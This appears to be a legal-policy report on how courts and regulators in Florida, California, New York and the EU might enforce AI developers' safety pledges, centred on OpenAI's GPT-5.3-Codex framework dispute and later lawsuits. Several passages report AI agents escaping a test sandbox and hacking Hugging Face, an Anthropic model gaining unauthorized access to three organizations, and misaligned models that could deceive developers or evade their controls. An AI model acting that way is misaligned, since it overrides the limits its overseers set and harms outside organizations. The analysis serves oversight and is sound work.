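Florida's nuisance statutes may create another problem. The one that authorizes the attorney general to sue refers to a nuisance that "exists", and it mainly concerns buildings and other places, such as illegal gambling houses. OpenAI can argue that a future chatbot does not yet exist and is not a place. The same statute also allows any citizen of the county to sue in the state's name. If a court accepted that the statute covered an AI model, a Florida version of Hunt might not need a personal injury.

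### Could OpenAI tell what the order required?

A company that disobeys an injunction can face fines for contempt of court, so it must be able to tell what the order forbids. Florida's rules require the judge to describe the forbidden conduct in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. The federal rules are similar.

This matters for safety pledges because a judge probably cannot write the obvious order, "follow your own safety framework". She would have to copy the relevant promise into the order and replace any vague parts, such as "sufficiently minimized" risk, with something a court could check.

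The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar shortcut in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). A trial judge had ordered a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's decision. The union's lawyer asked what that meant in practice, and the judge would not explain. When the dockworkers later went on strike, he fined the union $100,000 a day. The Supreme Court threw out the order and the fine because the order did not say what the union had to do.

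"No new models without independent safeguards" has the same weakness. OpenAI would need to know whether an update to an existing model counts as new, who is independent enough, and how good the safeguards must be. A clearer order might forbid OpenAI from releasing any model until a named outside evaluator had run a listed set of tests and reported the results to the court. Writing such an order would take expertise that most judges lack, although the two sides could propose wording.

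Judges are also reluctant to issue temporary orders that change the existing situation. Meyer's *Florida Preliminary Injunctions Must Merely Preserve the Status Quo* advises plaintiffs to seek only orders that keep things as they were just before the dispute. The federal decision *Doe v. Bonnell* requires an even stronger case for orders that go further. An order not to start a new model could preserve the status quo, but an order to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language would change a product that millions of people already use.

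In the example of the missing filter, the model was not on sale just before the dispute, so a subscriber who sues in the first week can argue that taking it offline restores the status quo. If she waits six months, the developer will argue that the status quo is a model people rely on. She should also ask the judge to keep the model offline until the filter works rather than to order the developer to build one, because judges grant the first type of order more easily.

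### Narrower orders than a ban

Even if a plaintiff proves a real danger, a judge should not ban something when a milder order would be enough. The U.S. Supreme Court said so in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about alfalfa that Monsanto had genetically engineered to survive a weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture had approved the crop without a full environmental study. A trial judge canceled the approval, but he also banned almost all planting nationwide and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until it finished the study.

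The Supreme Court held that he had gone too far. Canceling the approval might have been enough to protect the farmers who sued, and the department might have found a safe way to allow some planting, for example far from ordinary alfalfa.

OpenAI could suggest several milder orders in Florida. The court might make the company keep experimental agents off the internet, report every escape within a day, and use age checks and parental controls instead of excluding every teenager. Florida would have to explain why these orders would not work.

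In the hypothetical case, the developer might offer to block all questions about biology until the filter was ready. This would be a crude substitute, since it would also block students' legitimate questions, but it would remove much of the danger while keeping the model available for other uses, such as writing emails. If the model could not reliably refuse biology questions, it would have to stay offline.

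*Monsanto* also helps plaintiffs in one respect. The Court held that the alfalfa farmers had standing because the substantial risk that the engineered crop would pollinate theirs forced them to pay for testing, even if their plants were never contaminated. But in *Clapper*, the plaintiffs' spending did not give them standing because the danger was too speculative. A software company that had to strengthen its defenses after OpenAI's agents attacked similar companies would have a good argument that its position was closer to the farmers'.

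### Free speech and other states

OpenAI will probably argue that part of the proposed order violates the First Amendment. It has raised a free speech defense in a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has told a federal court that this defense cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

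Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another case about a chatbot's effect on a teenager, a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage to hold that they do. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors on First Amendment grounds. A complete ban on minors using ChatGPT would face a similar objection, since minors also use it for homework.

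The order about new models is easier to defend, because it restricts how a company builds a product, regardless of any opinion the product expresses. An order against false claims about safety is easier still to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

OpenAI can also object that a judge in one Florida county should not decide what a company may build in California. The U.S. Supreme Court allows states to regulate products brought in from other states, even if this changes how people elsewhere make them. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the farms were in other states. But an order that stopped OpenAI from training a model anywhere would go much further than that law, which covered only pork sold in California.

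Florida could follow the pork example by asking the judge to ban new models only within the state, unless they have independent safeguards. OpenAI could then either add the safeguards or stop offering those models to about 7 percent of the US population. This ban would be easier to defend in court, but it would do much less to protect Floridians, because an agent running in Texas can hack a computer in Miami.

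Jurisdiction could also be an obstacle. In a 2025 brief in another case, OpenAI argued that a court cannot grant an injunction against a company that lacks sufficient connections with the state. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users there, including thousands in Highlands County, which should be enough for claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI could still argue that those users don't give the court jurisdiction over claims about a model nobody in Florida has used.

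### Does a voluntary pause end the dispute?

OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, but it announced the pause before Florida filed its motion, so the pause is not evidence that the motion worked. Walker and Lotz reported on the day of the filing that OpenAI had "recently" announced the pause and would resume training only once it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements".

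OpenAI could use the pause to argue that the judge has nothing left to stop. Federal courts are suspicious of this argument because a defendant could stop when sued and resume once the case ended. Under the voluntary-cessation rule, the defendant must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List. The government later removed him and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not promised to act differently if similar circumstances arose again.

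A company can satisfy the rule by giving up its freedom to resume the conduct. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike accused a smaller company of copying its shoes, and the company responded by challenging Nike's trademark. Nike then made a permanent and unconditional promise not to sue over the shoes. The Court held that this promise ended the dispute.

OpenAI's pause looks more like the No Fly List case, because OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough for it to resume. Florida's courts have their own rules about when a dispute is over. However, the state's statute also covers anyone who "has violated" it, so a pause would not excuse earlier deception.

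The Supreme Court said in *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953) that a plaintiff whose lawsuit survives must still show "some cognizable danger of recurrent violation" to win an injunction. If the hypothetical developer installed its missing filter just before the hearing, the subscriber would have to explain why the developer might switch it off again. An internal email about switching it off when the next competitor launches would help her a great deal.

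### Eight more states sue

In October 2026, eight other state attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). Some of the states also want limits on models that improve themselves.

Concealment is a sensible basis for suing before a catastrophe, because the states can compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public, without having to prove how likely a disaster is. Like Florida, though, they seek a remedy that does not match the wrong they allege. A judge who finds that OpenAI hid a danger can order it to disclose the danger, but will need another reason to restrict how it does research.

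Eight separate cases could also produce eight different orders. One judge might allow self-improving models with outside supervision while another bans them altogether. OpenAI would then have to appeal or follow the strictest order that covers its research, and it could reasonably object to that.

The more likely outcome is a settlement. Attorneys general often sue large companies together and then negotiate a single set of terms. They did this with the tobacco industry in 1998, when cigarette makers agreed to limit their advertising and make enormous payments. OpenAI could agree to outside testing on terms its own engineers helped write, and a judge could approve those terms as a court order. The company could then no longer change the promise at will, and the states could enforce it without first finding someone who had been hurt.

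## A release said to breach the developer's own framework: GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model the company had treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards the framework required at that level.

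The GPT-5.3-Codex release is the closest real case to the hypothetical release without a filter. Nobody claimed that the missing safeguards had hurt anyone. But California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so the alleged breach of its pledge was also an alleged violation of state law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

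### The disputed wording

The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report released with the model, does list several safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and asked frequent users of its riskier abilities to verify their identity.

The complaint was about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive OpenAI's staff or sabotage their research. The framework's safeguards against misalignment apply when OpenAI uses a model on a large scale inside the company, so the alleged breach concerned OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.3-Codex more than its sale to customers.

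OpenAI sets out the framework's requirements in a table, with the dangers of each capability in one column and the safeguards in the next. A second table covers abilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Three passages matter:

| Part of the framework | Content | Which side it helps |
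|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project, since this entry does not mention autonomy |
| Dangers of High cybersecurity capability | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around OpenAI's controls could stop the company from tracking other risks | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area | Either, depending on whether the entry covers every High model or only autonomous ones |

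OpenAI says it meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both abilities. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it in future versions.

That reading is defensible, because each safeguard presumably addresses a danger in the column beside it, and the only danger there that involves a misaligned model also involves autonomy. But the Midas Project's reading is more natural. The safeguard has no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI did write a condition elsewhere in the same list, where it limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

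OpenAI also has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI concedes in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

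The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, which is very close to the framework's own example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could reply that its simulated networks were easier targets than real ones, with no defenders watching.

Whether the safeguards were in place is harder to dispute. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A judge would therefore mostly have to interpret a document, which judges do routinely, and would not have to estimate the chance of a disaster.

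The misuse safeguards would have been much harder to litigate. Testers working with earlier models found six techniques that consistently defeated one of the main filters, and the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still considered the risk "sufficiently minimized" because it expected to detect and ban the people who used such techniques. A judge could hardly call this a breach, since the framework lets OpenAI decide when a risk has been sufficiently minimized.

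### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

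SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

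The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the dangers of using its own models internally. But the law does not specify the thresholds or safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that an OpenAI violation would be "especially embarrassing" because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

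SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception covers only statements, so if a judge found OpenAI's reading reasonable but wrong, the company would have a defense to the charge that it misled the public about its compliance, but it would still have failed to comply. Its sincerity might reduce the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was. OpenAI would probably also argue that a court should not punish a company for breaking an unclear rule. The state could answer that SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally, and that OpenAI wrote the unclear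 rule.

### No victim needed, but only one enforcer

In the hypothetical case, California's attorney general would have to prove that the developer was large enough for the law to apply, that its framework promised the filter, and that it released the model without the filter. The state would not need to show that an epidemic was likely or that a subscriber had overpaid, so it would avoid the problem that defeated Hunt, and no one would have to put a dollar value on the lost safety.

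SB 53 allows a civil action for penalties "only by the Attorney General". The Midas Project could publicize its complaint but could not sue for the penalty. Nobody appears to have tested whether a private plaintiff can base an unfair-competition claim on a violation of the law. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

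Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the pledge, and the office has limited means of finding out about a breach. An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance, starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped that requirement. OpenAI happened to describe its monitoring candidly in a public report, but a company that said less might never attract a complaint.

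### The separate rights of whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

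These employees can sue if the company retaliates against them, which Steptoe, a law firm, describes as a private right of action for whistleblowers. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. The employee can also recover legal fees.

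A whistleblower can get a temporary injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that these protections were violated, a much easier standard to meet than the four-part test in *Winter*. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. The order protects the employee but doesn't take the model offline.

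An engineer who lost her job for reporting the missing filter would also easily establish standing, since she would have lost her salary. The main gap is in who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. A salesperson who saw the same test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

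### Can a court halt a release?

Only the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 mention injunctions. If the attorney general sued under the penalty section alone, the developer could pay the penalty and keep selling the model.

He could add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows him to seek an injunction against any unlawful practice. This seems compatible with SB 53, which states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. He would also have a better chance of getting an injunction than a private plaintiff. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county tried to stop a company from accepting hazardous waste that its permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court held that when a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, judges should presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the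 defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh the actual harms on both sides.

A developer that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars could probably show grave harm, so the size of the danger would matter again. The state would still start from a stronger position than the subscriber.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the remedy that most closely matched the alleged breach would have been an order restricting large-scale internal use until OpenAI had adequate safeguards against misalignment. This would have slowed the company's engineers without affecting customers. An order to withdraw the product would not have matched the alleged breach.

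### What a breach costs

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. On the lower of the earlier estimates, releasing the model three months early brought the developer $200 million in subscription revenue, or $1 million about every 11 hours. To take away that $200 million, the state would have to prove 200 violations at the maximum penalty. If the developer thought there was only a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, the suit would have to cover 400 violations for the expected penalty to equal that revenue.

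SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If each day without the filter were a separate violation, the penalty for three months would be about $91 million, still less than half the gain. Counting each subscriber as a violation would produce an enormous total but is hard to justify, because the duty is to follow one framework and the developer does not owe it to each customer separately.

The $1 million maximum is trivial for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's work, compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would still have been less than five hours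 of Anthropic's revenue.

The attorney general might win larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, even though its maximum is $2,500 per violation, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a similar one, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. A developer that had advertised the missing filter to millions of people as if it were in place could owe far more for the advertisements than for the breach.

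Besides the fine, a company that breaks the law might lose the trust of hospitals and banks that had asked about its safeguards, and subscribers could use the state's evidence in their own lawsuits. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said the law would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. Public accountability may matter more to a developer than a $1 million fine, though it is hard to measure.

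### How a company can change its pledge

A developer can avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. SB 53 allows this at any time without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This appears to let a developer delete its promise of a filter on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. The state could reply that the law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, so the old version should apply until the new one is published. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a model, summarizing the steps it took to follow its framework, which would make a secret change risky. Requiring developers to publish changes 30 days before they take effect would close this loophole.

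A developer can drop a major pledge without involving SB 53, as Anthropic did. On February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause. It argued that if it paused while competitors carried on, less careful companies might take the lead. GovAI points out that the earlier commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

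Version 3.0 keeps Anthropic's existing protections. It turns several stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and adds regular reports on overall risk and a list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". GovAI's researchers at first reacted badly, but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't fulfil.

Anthropic did not need to justify the change under SB 53, because the policy was not its legal framework. Before the law took effect, Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, and said the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

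OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53. The new document's second tier for cyberattacks closely follows the old definition of High, but it requires only "appropriate" measures at that tier and does not specify safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project would therefore find it much harder to make the same complaint today.

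The attorney general could still argue that the more detailed documents count as a framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has said which one. The rule against misleading statements is a safer basis for a claim, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. But a promise made sincerely isn't false just because the company later broke it.

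### Do enforceable pledges become weaker?

These two companies are the best evidence for the argument that enforcement weakens pledges. If a company can be fined for breaking a detailed promise but not a vague one, its lawyers will prefer the vague one. Both companies kept their detailed commitments in a voluntary document and put more flexible language in the one the state can enforce. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found even OpenAI's voluntary document too weak, based on the version in force during the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

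The timing fits the argument less well for Anthropic's pause commitment. That commitment was outside the company's SB 53 framework when Anthropic dropped it, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason. A safety policy can also put pressure on a company without any threat of a fine. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding one could force a costly slowdown.

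Companies also failed to keep pledges before anyone could enforce them. Gallagher reports that in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on one honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If companies can ignore unenforced pledges this easily, some of the pledges that a law seems to weaken were not worth much to begin with.

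Two common criticisms of SB 53 are also in some tension. If a $1 million fine is too small to make a company keep its promises, it is probably too small to make the company rewrite them. Both criticisms could still be right if companies care mainly about the embarrassment of an official finding that they broke the law, which seems plausible. Raising the fine might then affect the wording of pledges less than people fear.

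A fair test would compare developers subject to such a law with similar ones that are not, but there are too few developers to do this well. The evidence so far suggests that SB 53 gave companies a reason to separate legal promises from voluntary ones, but not that it caused the wider retreat from pausing.

The obvious remedy is for someone other than the company to set a minimum standard. Gallagher compares this with financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define best practices. An expert board could revise its rules faster than a legislature, but it would still have to decide how safe is safe enough, which SB 53 leaves to the companies.

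### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside the law

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which its models carried out during an internal test.

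Three of the law's four types of incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A break-in that cost a company money but injured nobody does not qualify. SB 53's reporting duty therefore retains much of the injury problem that its penalty section removes.

The fourth type, which needs no victim, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes behavior during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes this to cover OpenAI's test. The attorney general could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive the company. He would still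 need to show that the models used deception, and exploiting a software flaw is not always deceptive.

An incident that a company doesn't have to report can still involve a breach of its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, which were also at issue in February. The incident makes the February complaint look more important, but it involved different models, and nobody has shown that the missing safeguards would have prevented it.

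On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also wanted better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Because the monitoring duty would cover conduct that "could" bypass controls, it would apply before anyone was hurt.

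OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor signed it, and some observers doubted its motives. Another Fortune (2026) report notes that stronger safeguards can be expensive and that OpenAI's had required "substantial engineering work". A company that has already paid for such safeguards has an interest in making its competitors pay too. The proposal was still sensible, but it addressed monitoring and security, and would not by itself have raised the penalty or let anyone else enforce the law. With only days left in the legislative session, it was unclear whether California could adopt it in time.

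### The attorney general responds

On August 3, the attorneys general of fifteen other states, including Florida and Texas, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have violated existing consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked OpenAI to stop the type of hacking test that had led to the incident until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They called the danger an "imminent risk", but their letter does not bind OpenAI as a court order would.

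California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies were complying with California law.

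Bonta sued OpenAI in November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he said the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes him accusing the company of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that he accused it of making deceptive safety claims. Claims of deception and public nuisance don't depend on SB 53.

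The state sued after there was a victim, although SB 53 had allowed it to act on a broken framework since January. Bonta may have had good reasons, since the February dispute depended on ambiguous wording and carried a fine of perhaps $1 million, while the July incident was serious and OpenAI had admitted it. But an official with limited time will often prefer a case in which harm has occurred, even if the law does not require harm.

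Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI that he does not have with its competitors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises how charities use their assets. When the company restructured in 2025, he used that authority to negotiate concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The restructuring terms also preserved the power of a safety committee at the nonprofit to halt a model's release.

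This kind of agreement avoids the standing problem because the promise is made to the state. If OpenAI broke a specific term, for example by ignoring the committee's order to halt a release, Bonta could ask a court to enforce it without showing that anyone had been hurt. A general promise to prioritize safety would be much harder to enforce, since OpenAI could point to almost any safety spending as evidence that it had complied. The committee could also approve a release that outsiders considered reckless.

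### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, brought the law closer to SB 53 and cut the penalties.

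| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |

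The higher penalty for repeat violations is an improvement, but the hypothetical developer's early release would earn $3 million in about 33 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers may be more useful, because it could notice a breach that an attorney general with many other responsibilities would miss.

New York's attorney general also has a general power to seek injunctions against "repeated" or persistent illegal conduct. State law counts a single practice as repeated if it affects more than one person, so one release without a promised safeguard might qualify. As in California, the state would have to combine two laws to halt a model, and no court has ruled on whether it can.

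Congress could override both laws. Gallagher notes that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. In June, OpenAI instead proposed a federal system that would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the White House's approach, a customer might still be able to sue over a broken pledge, but the attorneys general could lose the only statutes that make breaking a safety framework illegal in itself.

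## Regulators that need no injured party: the EU AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can tell a developer to withdraw a model without going to court, whereas a US state attorney general who suspects a broken pledge has to persuade a judge first. In 2026, the AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, both questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

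Neither regulator has to find an injured person. The AI Office acts by administrative decision, so it doesn't have to show standing in court. The FTC sometimes sues in federal court, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that breaking a federal law injures the government's sovereignty, which is enough for standing under Article III.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

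The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The risks include biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

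Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office and follow it, and to release a model only after judging the model's systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code and Meta refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

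SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires it to reduce the risk, and the framework is one way to show that it has. Under the EU Act, a developer therefore gains less by rewriting its framework than it would under SB 53, since it must still reduce the risk. But a developer that breaks its framework does not automatically break the Act, because it can argue that another safeguard was good enough.

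### From a request for documents to a recall

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate:

1. The AI Office can require documents and information about a model.
2. If that is not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code.
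3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. An order to reduce a systemic risk has to follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern".
4. In the most extreme case, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion.

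The 3 percent ceiling in Article 101 of the Act also applies to a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access. Christoph instead gives a lower maximum for those failures, 1 percent or €7.5 million.

A developer under scrutiny can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. That would turn a safety pledge into a duty owed to a regulator, much like the terms California's attorney general negotiated when OpenAI restructured.

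All these powers began on schedule on August 2, 2026. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Christoph, writing about the draft in May, found that it left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The final version also put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). ChatGPT is one example. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

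### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

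The Commission had more specific concerns about OpenAI and Anthropic, and was already talking to both in July about models that had hacked outside organizations, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

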